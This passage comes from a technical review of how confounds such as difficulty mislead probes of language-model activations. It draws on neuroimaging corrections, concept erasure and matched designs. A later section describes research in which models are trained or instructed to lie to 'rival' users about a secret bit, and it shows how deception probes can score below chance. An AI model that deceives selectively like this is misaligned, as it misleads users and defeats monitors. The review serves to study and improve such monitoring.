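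To find out why, Snoek and colleagues simulated a dataset of 1,000 items. Balancing it by subsampling raised the decoder's accuracy from 59% to 80%. The decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded items but only 20% of those that remained. They conclude that subsampling tends to discard hard cases, which inflates accuracy, and that the decoder will do worse on ordinary data.

The simulation exaggerates the effect because it uses the dataset with the largest improvement out of 1,000. It is also debatable whether the improvement is a bias. As described, the choice of items depends on the confound and the label but not on the features. The same pattern could appear if the confound had been masking a real signal. Suppose that being male raises some feature and having a large brain lowers it by the same amount. The two effects cancel in a man with a large brain, so he is harder to classify than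 a man with a small one. Balancing mostly discards typical people, such as men with large brains, for whom the feature is useless. The higher accuracy would then be correct for a population in which sex and brain size are unrelated, but not for the actual population.

Balancing works as intended for a probe that detects only difficulty. In the 200-question example, one can keep 10 right and 10 wrong answers to easy questions, and 30 right and 30 wrong answers to hard ones. This discards 120 answers, or 60% of the data. The discarded answers are right answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones, which such a probe classifies correctly, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

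Chyzhyk and colleagues keep more of the data by balancing only the test set and training on everything else. Their algorithm removes four participants at a time from the test set until the confound and the target are close to independent. This doesn't alter any features, so there is no risk of subtracting too much. But if the confound and the target are very closely related, the algorithm may pick the same test set every time, which leaves only one real test. The training data also remain confounded, so a probe may learn to rely on difficulty even when the activations contain a better signal.

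### The same analysis approach

Because corrections can fail in unexpected ways, *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) recommends testing the whole procedure on data where the right result is known. Researchers run the unchanged decoding analysis on the experiment's design variables, on control measurements such as reaction times, and on simulated noise.

Their main example is an experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two. If the brain does not distinguish A from B, and measured activity is 10 on every first trial and 20 on every second, both conditions average 15 and a t-test correctly finds no difference. A decoder tested on a run in which A came first is trained on the other three runs, where A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so it learns that A is higher.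 In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the decoder gets both wrong. The same happens when each of the other runs is held out, so its accuracy is 0%.

If reaction times follow the same pattern, a t-test on them will also find no difference, and the researcher may wrongly rule out a confound. Running the decoder on the reaction times reveals the problem, because accuracy is again 0%. Holding out two runs with opposite orders fixes this and brings accuracy to exactly 50%. Datasets for probes can have the same flaw. If a researcher balances difficulty by pairing each true statement with a false one, both members of a pair should go into the same fold.

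Görgen and colleagues also describe a case from real fMRI data. Volunteers pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button 3 times, and the analysis produced one activity estimate for each button in each run. A linear decoder could tell the buttons apart in large areas of the brain within two seconds of the press, before blood oxygen could have responded. It could do this because an average of 3 trials has twice the random spread of an average of 12. Even if the two classes have the same mean and normally distributed noise, a single cut-off above that mean can reach about 58% accuracy, because values that high come mostly from the noisier class. When the researchers used 12 presses of each button, the early signal disappeared. The same problem could affect a probe trained on activations averaged over several attempts at a question, if there are more right attempts than wrong ones.

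Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, used this approach to choose between corrections. They predicted from brain scans which of about 1,182 young people would misuse alcohol by age 22, with sex and recruitment site as confounds. For each correction, they checked whether the scans still predicted sex and site, and whether sex and site still predicted misuse. Before any correction, all of these predictions succeeded.

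After confound regression, some nonlinear classifiers could still detect the confounds in the scans. Subsampling, which discards participants, removed the link between the confounds and drinking, but the scans then no longer predicted binge drinking significantly. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the loss of 100 to 250 training participants. They chose instead to repeat participants from the smaller groups in the training data, which also removed the link but kept everyone. With this correction, brain structure predicted alcohol misuse with 73% to 78% accuracy. Subsampling raised performance for Snoek and colleagues, but these results show that it doesn't always do so.

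A researcher can check a correctness probe the same way, by training the same kind of probe to predict difficulty from the corrected activations and testing whether this second probe fails on new questions.

### Confound leakage

Confound regression can also add the confound to the data. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, demonstrated this by treating the target itself as the confound. They trained a small decision tree, which classifies by a series of cut-offs, to predict which bank customers would sign up for a deposit. Subtracting everything that the target predicts should make decoding harder, but it raised the tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98.

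To check whether the correction had uncovered a hidden signal, they shuffled each feature across customers, which destroys any real relation to the target. The AUROC on the shuffled data was 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the information about the target must have come from the correction.

This can happen when a feature takes only certain values. Suppose a whole-number feature averages 2.3 in one class and 2.1 in the other. Subtracting these averages turns values of 2 and 3 into −0.3 and 0.7 in the first class, and into −0.1 and 0.9 in the second. A decision tree can then identify the class from the decimals, even if the original feature was useless. The test data have the same problem because the correction uses each test item's own confound value.

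Hamdan and colleagues repeated the test on ten standard datasets. Correcting for the target improved decision trees on eight of them and small neural networks on seven. Performance fell, as it should, with logistic regression, which is linear, so linear probes are probably fairly safe. Real confounds are never identical to the target, but simulated confounds with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 also seemed to leak in five of the ten datasets. The three-layer network that Seo and colleagues used to predict LLaMA's mistakes could be affected.

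The shuffling test is easy to apply to activations, but it can miss leakage. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the leak depended on how the feature was distributed within each group, and shuffling across groups destroyed these distributions too. Shuffling within each group revealed the leak.

A better score after correction can come from leakage, but it can also come from removing a confound that had masked a signal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions of cognitive test scores after removing sex, age and education. The paper attributes the improvement to leakage because the confounds correlated strongly with the scores and there were many features. That is plausible, but a shuffling test would be stronger evidence.

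### Erasing a concept from activations

Language model researchers have developed similar methods, called concept erasure, often to remove information about gender. An early one is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020). It trains a linear classifier for the unwanted attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats many times. When the attribute has two values, such as easy and hard, each round removes one dimension from the activations.

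Most of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the two group averages. The single projection hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well. After the first eight rounds, removing random directions gave similar results to continuing INLP, so the later rounds probably removed mostly unrelated information.

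*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute with lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations. This holds for any convex loss, such as the one used to train most probes. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activations, and with a convex loss, replacing each output with its class average can't increase the expected loss. If all the classes share the same average, this replacement produces a constant guess, so the classifier can't do better than a constant.

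The method in *LEACE* makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. When difficulty has two levels, this removes one direction.

*LEACE* also connects this method with confound regression. When the attribute of every item is known, the smallest change that removes the correlation leaves exactly the regression residual. However, confound regression needs the difficulty of each new question, while an eraser needs difficulty labels only for fitting.

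A third option is to regress difficulty out of the probe's score rather than the activations, as Lu does with other variables. If the probe's weights w are fixed, this gives the same score as correcting the activations, because w·(h − βc) = w·h − (w·β)c, where h is the activation vector, c is the difficulty, and β is the vector of coefficients from regressing h on c. But a researcher who corrects the activations can also retrain the probe, and the new probe may pick up a weaker correctness signal that the first one did not use.

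| Method | What it removes | Difficulty needed for new questions | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confound regression | The part of each activation that difficulty predicts linearly | Yes | Nonlinear traces of difficulty |
| INLP | One direction per round | No | Nonlinear traces, with more unrelated information lost |
| LEACE | One direction for two levels of difficulty | No | Nonlinear traces, such as differences in spread |
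| Regression on probe scores | The part of the score that difficulty predicts linearly | Yes | All the difficulty information in the activations |

A linear correction can leave a variable's nonlinear effects untouched. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* (Ren, Luo and Zhang, 2021), 22 volunteers tracked the proportion p of dots of one colour. Their brain activity encoded p after about 300 milliseconds and p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty, after about 400. The proportions were spread evenly around one half, so p and p(1 − p) had essentially no linear correlation, even though p completely determines p(1 − p). Regressing out p would therefore leave the uncertainty signal in place. A language model's activations might likewise encode how close its chance of success is to 50%, and a nonlinear probe could still use that information after a linear correction.

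Researchers can fit a more flexible regression to catch such traces. Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that an overly flexible model will also fit chance patterns, and that subtracting its predictions may remove some of the signal of interest.

### If knowledge is what makes a question easy

Removing difficulty also removes part of the label. In the 200-question example, difficulty level and correctness correlate at about 0.61, so regressing out the level removes 37.5% of the variance in correctness (the squared correlation). It removes this share whether the easy questions are easy because they are short or because the model has learned the facts they ask for.

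Suppose a probe's score is 1.5 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with normally distributed noise, and doesn't otherwise depend on difficulty. Its AUROC is 0.86. If 90% of the easy answers and only 30% of the hard ones are right, its average score is still 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 standard deviations higher on easy questions, and regressing out difficulty subtracts this difference.

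| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 6,300 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| a hard question | an easy question | 300 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| a question of the same level | a question of the same level | 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The AUROC falls to 0.73 even though the probe never used difficulty, so a drop after confound regression is not enough to show that a probe relied on the confound. Comparing answers only within each difficulty level avoids this problem, and the AUROC is then still 0.86.

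LEACE would do more damage here. If the activations encode only correctness, the average activations for easy and hard questions differ only along the correctness direction. LEACE removes that direction entirely, so the ideal probe's score falls to 0.5, the same as for a probe that detects only difficulty.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. To apply their argument to the example, let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations for right and wrong answers after difficulty is erased. Suppose right answers have the same average on easy and hard questions, and so do wrong answers. The average over all easy questions is then m₀ + 0.9(m₁ − m₀), and over all hard questions it is m₀ + 0.3(m₁ − m₀). Erasing difficulty makes these averages equal, which is possible only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear correctness signal remains. So if any such signal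 survives, difficulty must still leave a linear trace among the right answers, the wrong answers or both.

In one test from a study of privacy in medical images, He and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Across all images, a classifier then detected tubes less well than would be possible from the diagnosis alone, but it could still detect them among images with the same diagnosis.

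Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences that the unwanted attribute makes within each class of the task. For a correctness probe, it would remove the differences between easy and hard questions separately among the right answers and among the wrong ones. In the example, the ideal probe would keep its AUROC of 0.86 and the difficulty detector would fall to 0.5. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE restored most of the linear performance lost with LEACE. He and colleagues tested only image models, so it is unknown whether TC-LEACE works as well on a language model's activations.

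Correcting for difficulty doesn't help if difficulty means the model's own success rate on a question and the probe reads the activations before the model starts to answer. Those activations are the same for every attempt at the question, so once the success rate is known exactly, they can't help predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. A perfect correction therefore leaves the probe at chance, however well the model represents what it knows. To test for such a representation, researchers have to control for something else, such as difficulty for people or for other models. This only partly solves the problem, because people and other models also tend to find widely known facts easy, so controlling for their success removes some of the signal that reflects what the model knows.

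The same dilemma arises in brain imaging. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) predicted grip strength from brain scans of 1,045 people. Depending on the type of scan, the predictions explained 11% to 54% of the variance in strength, but at most 7.5% after correction for sex. They then predicted sex with accuracies of 68% to 93%, which fell to between 57% and 69% after correction for strength. They call sex a clear confound, which is reasonable if one wants to learn about strength. But correcting for either variable weakens prediction of the other, so we can't tell from these results alone which variable the scans reflect.

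A decoder that still works after the correction is easier to interpret. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) used brain activity during training to predict whether people would later act out of habit or in pursuit of a goal. Goal-directed people had responded faster during training, so the researchers regressed response rates out of the scans. A linear decoder still had an AUROC of 0.67 on 36 new people. If fast responding is part of being goal-directed, the correction may have removed some real signal, and the true AUROC could be higher.

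### When the measure of difficulty is poor

Regression removes only the difficulty that the researcher has measured. How hard a problem is for people, for instance, is only a partial substitute for how hard it is for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success. Regressing human difficulty out of those predictions would remove 42% of their variance when the model reasons briefly and 20% when it reasons at length, leaving most of what the probe detected about the model's own difficulty.

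Measuring the model's own success rate directly introduces sampling error. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the researcher estimates each one from n attempts, regression on the estimates removes a fraction

n / (n + 2)

of the variance that the true success rate contributes to an activation. With 50 attempts this is 96%, but with five it is only 71%. A probe that detects nothing except difficulty could then still score above chance after the correction, and look as if it had found something more.

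The attempts used to measure difficulty also have to be different from the ones the probe classifies. With a single attempt per question, the estimated success rate is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so it is identical to the label. Hamdan and colleagues constructed this case on purpose, using the target as its own confound. With five attempts, each answer makes up a fifth of its own difficulty score, so the regression removes some of the label along with the difficulty.

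## Matched designs and cases where truth and its correlates disagree

If both sides of a comparison are equally difficult, the researcher doesn't have to measure difficulty or subtract its effect. But cases matched on difficulty can still differ in other properties that correlate with truth. Some researchers have therefore looked for cases where truth and a rival explanation predict opposite results.

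### True and false versions of one sentence

The simplest matched design for statement truth is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ by one word, one true and one false. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France" concern the same fact, so a probe that detects only how obscure the fact is will give both about the same score. The sentences still contain different names, so a well-designed dataset also includes a true sentence about Rome, such as "Rome is the capital of Italy."

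Even in a matched design, "Paris" appears with "capital of France" more often than "Rome" does in the model's training text, so a probe could detect this association without detecting truth. Negated sentences separate the two, because "Paris is not the capital of France" is false but still contains the associated words.

| Sentence | True? | Do the city and "capital of France" go together? |
|---|---|---|
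| Paris is the capital of France. | yes | yes |
| Rome is the capital of France. | no | no |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | no | yes |
| Rome is not the capital of France. | yes | no |

In the first two rows the columns agree, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could be decoding either one. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in 2024 that the direction they learned from affirmative sentences combined a general truth direction with a second one that depended on whether the sentence was negated. They separated the two by adding negated sentences to the training data.

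### Right and wrong answers to one question

Researchers studying answer correctness can hold difficulty fixed by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question, as Bulut did. This can greatly change the result. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines several measures of how certain a model is about the tokens it writes. One of them, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.801 when the right and wrong answers came from different questions, but only 0.583 when they came from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because about 99% of all right–wrong pairs came from different questions. Different-question pairs gave the higher score in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

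Researchers can also use the pairing in training. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. In its later experiments, it averages the activations over all attempts at a problem and subtracts that average from each attempt's activations. The probe's direction is then the average of the successful attempts minus the average of the failed ones. Without the subtraction, this direction would point partly from hard problems to easy ones, because more of the successes come from easy problems. The probe's score is its AUROC within each problem, averaged over problems.

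That kind of average can be unstable. If a probe is guessing, the AUROC for a problem with m right and n wrong attempts has a variance of

(m + n + 1) / (12mn).

For a problem with 128 right and 128 wrong attempts, the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04. With 246 right and 10 wrong, the standard deviation is 0.09, yet both problems count equally in the average. Bulut found that the small amount of information about individual attempts in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's activations was concentrated in three problems with few failures, where chance would also produce the largest deviations.

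Within-question comparisons can also go wrong if researchers estimate difficulty from the same attempts. As a precaution, they commonly leave out the attempt in question and use the success rate of the others. Suppose a model gets five of eight attempts right. The success rate of the others is 4/7 for each right attempt and 5/7 for each wrong one. This estimate ranks every wrong attempt above every right one, so its AUROC within the question is 0. If a researcher adds it to a probe's inputs, the within-question score no longer measures only what the activations contribute.

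Attempts at the same question can also differ in more than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies a probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only attempts that have not yet stated an answer. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same logic question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so this is well above the 50% expected by chance, and difficulty can't explain it because both attempts are at the same question. But on a second set of questions, the effect was strongest in pairs where the wrong attempt would state its answer before the right one did. The probe may therefore partly detect how soon an attempt will reach a conclusion. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text also contained much of the information.

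Within-question comparisons require questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. When Lu had Qwen2.5-7B answer 17,856 questions about film roles eight times each, it gave usable right and wrong answers to only 1,101 (6%), so within-question results don't cover the rest.

### Different questions of equal difficulty

Researchers with only one attempt per question can still compare different questions of equal difficulty. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, used this comparison to test a method that estimates whether a model's answer is right. The method finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often the model succeeded. It also shows the model some of these cases, asks for a revised confidence, and averages this with the success rate. The method doesn't use activations, but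 the same test would work for a probe.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models on nine benchmarks. For each model, they sorted the questions into four strata of difficulty by how many of the other three models solved them, from none to all three. They calculated the AUROC for right versus wrong answers within each stratum, then averaged the strata, weighting each by its number of right–wrong pairs. The table gives averages over the four models for some of the benchmarks.

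| Benchmark | Stated confidence, all pairs | Stated confidence, equal difficulty | Full method, all pairs | Full method, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.815 | 0.817 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 0.845 | 0.746 | 0.904 | 0.808 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.702 | 0.660 | 0.865 | 0.722 |
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 0.717 | 0.704 | 0.865 | 0.839 |
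| Average of all nine | 0.765 | 0.736 | 0.844 | 0.788 |

The method stayed above chance in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it estimates more than difficulty, since difficulty is constant within each stratum.

But three other models' results measure difficulty only roughly, so questions in the same stratum can still differ a lot. Suppose all four models have the same success rate on any given question, and these rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. As in the earlier calculation, a score equal to this rate has an AUROC of 0.83 over all questions. Among questions that all three other models solved, the success rate averages 80% but still varies, and the score has an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC is also 0.78 among questions that none of them solved, and 0.74 in each of the two middle strata. The weighted average across the four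 strata is 0.75.

A score that measures only difficulty would fall from 0.83 to just 0.75 in this test, so the fall from 0.844 to 0.788 can't rule out difficulty as the main explanation. Using more reference attempts helps slowly, and even with 50 per question instead of three, the difficulty score would reach about 0.59.

The test also leaves out what makes a question hard for a particular model. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the record of past tasks supplies that information. This model-specific difficulty is also the more serious confound for a correctness probe.

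The test is more informative when a score hardly changes. The full method's score fell by only 0.004 on MMLU-Pro, so difficulty shared with the other models probably contributed little there. On LiveCodeBench, its score fell by 0.143.

### Correctness against self-judgement

Matching does not show which of the remaining differences a probe detects. A probe for answer correctness, for example, may detect whether the model itself classifies the answer as correct, since a model is more likely to do so when the answer is right.

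Lu tested this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using maths problems with numerical answers and questions about who played a given character in a given film. When eight attempts at a question produced both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and recorded the activations at each answer's last token. Lu then asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model answered clearly both times, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

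This produces four cells. The last column gives the number of maths answers from Qwen2.5-7B in each.

| Cell | By the answer key | By the model's own verdict | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | 2,139 |
| B | right | wrong | 168 |
| C | wrong | right | 1,719 |
| D | wrong | wrong | 588 |

Comparing cells B and C can distinguish the two explanations. A correctness probe should score B above C, since the answers in B are right, and a self-judgement probe should score C above B. Cells A and D don't help, because both probes would score A above D.

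Lu built two directions from the average activations μ of the four cells:

W(self) = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W(correct) = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2.

The first direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, computed separately among right answers and among wrong ones, then averaged. The second is the difference between right and wrong answers, computed separately among endorsed answers and among rejected ones, then averaged. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the direction obtained by comparing only the answers on which the answer key and the model agree.

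A simple model of the activations shows what decides the order of B and C along that combined direction. Let o be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Suppose that the activations are

x = αou + βsv + noise,

where u and v are the directions for correctness and self-judgement, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects. (Lu also includes an interaction between them, which cancels.) Then μ_A − μ_D = 2αu + 2βv, while μ_C − μ_B = −2αu + 2βv. The product of the two is the amount by which C scores above B on average:

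4β²‖v‖² − 4α²‖u‖².

If this is positive, self-judgement has the larger effect on the activations. Correctness may still have an effect of its own.

### What transferred

Lu fitted the directions on one kind of question and applied them unchanged to the B and C answers of the other kind. Lu also fitted a third direction without any self-judgement labels, by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones, which is how many researchers build a truth direction. Because every question contributes one right and one wrong answer, its difficulty cancels out. All values in the table are AUROCs averaged over the middle and later layers.

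| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels only: C above B | W(self): C above B | W(correct): B above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
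| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight transfers, W(correct), the direction fitted on correctness labels alone, ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, although one of these reversals is within the margin of error. W(self) kept its expected order in every transfer. Pairing the answers had removed the question's difficulty, but W(correct) still tracked something correlated with correctness.

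The change of subject isn't the main reason. When Lu fitted and tested W(correct) on different questions of the same kind, it still fell below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on maths, which scored 0.693.

The correctness labels explain part of this. In the maths sample, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so right and wrong answers also differ, on average, in self-judgement. But that can't explain why W(correct) reverses, because W(correct) compares right and wrong answers with the same verdict. One minus its AUROC is within 0.05 of the W(self) value in six of the eight transfers. So W(correct), which was meant to isolate correctness, favours endorsed answers about as strongly as W(self), the direction meant to isolate self-judgement.

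A possible reason is that a yes-or-no verdict measures self-judgement only coarsely, just as three other models give only a coarse measure of difficulty. The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a typical right answer in A and 0.75 for a typical wrong one in C. Both answers count as endorsed, but μ_A − μ_C would still include the difference in how strongly the model endorses them.

The transferred direction still tracks correctness to some extent. In a regression that used all four cells and compared answers to the same question, scores along W(correct) rose with both correctness (coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23) and self-judgement (0.35 to 0.69). Such a direction would look like a working correctness probe on ordinary answers, where the two variables mostly agree. When they conflict, the scores follow self-judgement because its effect is larger.

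### Lu's controls and the limits of the conflict test

Lu tested several other explanations, in most cases by measuring the gap between the two AUROCs, W(self) minus W(correct). This gap originally ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 across the eight transfers.

- Estimating both directions from differences between answers to the same question left gaps of 0.130 to 0.748.
- Removing the effects of the answer's length and its average token probability left gaps of 0.180 to 0.751.
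- Matching the B and C answers on total length left a gap of at least 0.198, although in one case this meant discarding 82% of the answers.
- Shuffling the labels before fitting, or using random directions, gave gaps that averaged about zero.

Lu also applied the directions to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and to TruthfulQA, where each question came with one true and one false answer. Here Lu inserted the answers instead of letting the model write them. In all 16 tests, W(self) scored above 0.5 and W(correct) scored below 0.5. In one test, from films to TruthfulQA with OLMo, the gap disappeared after Lu corrected for the answer's letter and probability.

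The directions may respond to the model saying "Yes" rather than to its judgement. To check, Lu asked for the verdicts on these two datasets again as the letters X and Y, and swapped the letters' meanings. The gap remained positive in all 16 tests, but in four of them the margin of error included zero. Each of those four tests had only 4 or 13 right answers that the model rejected.

On the film questions, an answer's average token probability ranked B above C in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.546 to 0.692, so the models' outputs contained some information about correctness that their verdicts did not reflect. On maths, it ranked C above B in all four models.

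Lu's directions are also only differences between averages. A classifier trained to minimise errors across all four cells could give more weight to whatever separates B from C, even if that signal is weak. So although Lu's results show that a common way of finding a correctness signal mostly finds something else, they don't rule out a usable correctness signal in these activations.

The choice of conflict cases matters too, as it did for questions on which two models disagree. The model's verdict is wrong in every B and C case. If the verdict comes from a best estimate, encoded in the activations, of whether an answer is right, that estimate will usually be wrong in these cases as well. A probe that read it perfectly would then score C above B. This result therefore counts against the claim that a probe detects errors that the model's verdict misses, but the probe may still be reading the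 model's estimate of what is true. A warning about confident mistakes requires a probe that detects the missed errors.

It is uncertain how far the result extends. The sample contains only questions with mixed results and clear verdicts, so it can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. For Qwen2.5-7B on films, 912 pairs remained from the 17,856 questions. The verdicts are sometimes poor. For example, Llama rejected 78% of its film answers in the sample, including two thirds of the right ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. A stronger model might represent correctness more distinctly, or its verdicts might be right more often, which would make conflict cases harder to find.

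### Two labels that agree on every training example

In Lu's data, the two labels disagree often enough to compare them. Jayabahu studied the extreme case, aliasing, in which they agree on every training example. In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

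Each trial has two labels, the true bit and the answer that the rules prescribe, which are identical with an ally and opposite with a rival. If a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest, they can't tell from the training labels whether the probe decodes the truth or the prescribed answer.

It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to 1. Training it on either label gives the same scores, because the labels are the same. Let S₁ be the score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and S₀ the score on one whose true bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

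P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

The prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. As a probe for the prescribed answer, its AUROC is therefore

P(S₀ > S₁) + ½ P(S₀ = S₁).

The sum is P(S₁ > S₀) + P(S₀ > S₁) + P(S₁ = S₀), which covers every possible outcome and so equals 1.

A truth probe with an AUROC near 0 on lies is also a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer. Researchers sometimes train a truth probe on honest behaviour, test it on a model that has learned to deceive, and find a score below chance. That score alone does not show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because the probe may be decoding the prescribed answer.

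Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by rewarding the right kind of answer, and gave other models only instructions to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu fitted one truth probe on ally trials and another on ally and rival trials together, then tested both on new rival trials. The table gives AUROCs at the final layer.

| Model | Share of rivals it lied to | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
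|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row is the clearest case. Gemma lied to every rival, and the probe fitted on allies ranked the true bits almost perfectly backwards. The probe fitted on both groups ranked them perfectly, so the activations still contained the bit.

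The second probe must label the bit correctly for both allies and rivals, so reversing the sign of the first probe wouldn't be enough. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can express that rule, so the probe must use some other trace of the bit.

In the last two rows, the model gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time, instead of learning to lie selectively. The probe fitted on allies did not reverse there, so aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one.

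The comparison has two main weaknesses. The probe fitted on both groups used about 700 examples and the other about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. Some of the improvement could come from the extra data, or from seeing rival trials at all, and not from separating the labels as such. (More data alone would hardly turn 0.006 into 1.000, though, because the probe fitted on allies was already consistent. It was consistently backwards.)

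The other weakness is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that finds it at the final layer may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than what the model believes. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the number of items in two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both groups stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests that the probe was reading the result of the comparison. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably, so consistent lying and a near-zero score have appeared together only when the prompt states the bit.

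Fitting a probe on both groups also requires examples of lies for which the truth is known. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying won't have any such examples.

### Refitting a probe or keeping it frozen

Researchers who compare several prompts or training stages often fit a new probe for each. If the scores differ, either the activations have changed or the probes use different directions. Brain-imaging researchers face the same ambiguity when they train a separate decoder for each volunteer.

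Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals, one of which served as the reference. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu compared a probe refitted on that instruction's ally trials with a frozen probe, fitted once on the reference. The frozen probe's AUROC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth.

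The refitted and frozen probes differed most under one instruction. Both were 100% accurate on its held-out ally trials, so the usual validation gave no reason to prefer either. On its rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Aliasing probably explains how this can happen, because the ally trials are equally consistent with a boundary that follows the truth, one that follows the prescribed answer, or anything in between. A small change in the activations may be enough to move a refitted probe from one boundary to another.

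The model's behaviour doesn't explain why the refitted probes' scores differ. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to about 80% of rivals, and the two rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took a direction fitted on the stated bit in the rewarded Gemma model and tested it on the version of the task where the model has to infer the bit. Its score fell as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000, so the information was present but lay along a different direction. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted probes side by side before interpreting a difference as a change in the model's representation.

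### Measuring the overlap before training

Researchers can find out how closely two labels agree without training a probe. Some deception probes use the instruction, to be honest or to deceive, as the label, although the intended target is whether the model lies. If the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree on a share

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

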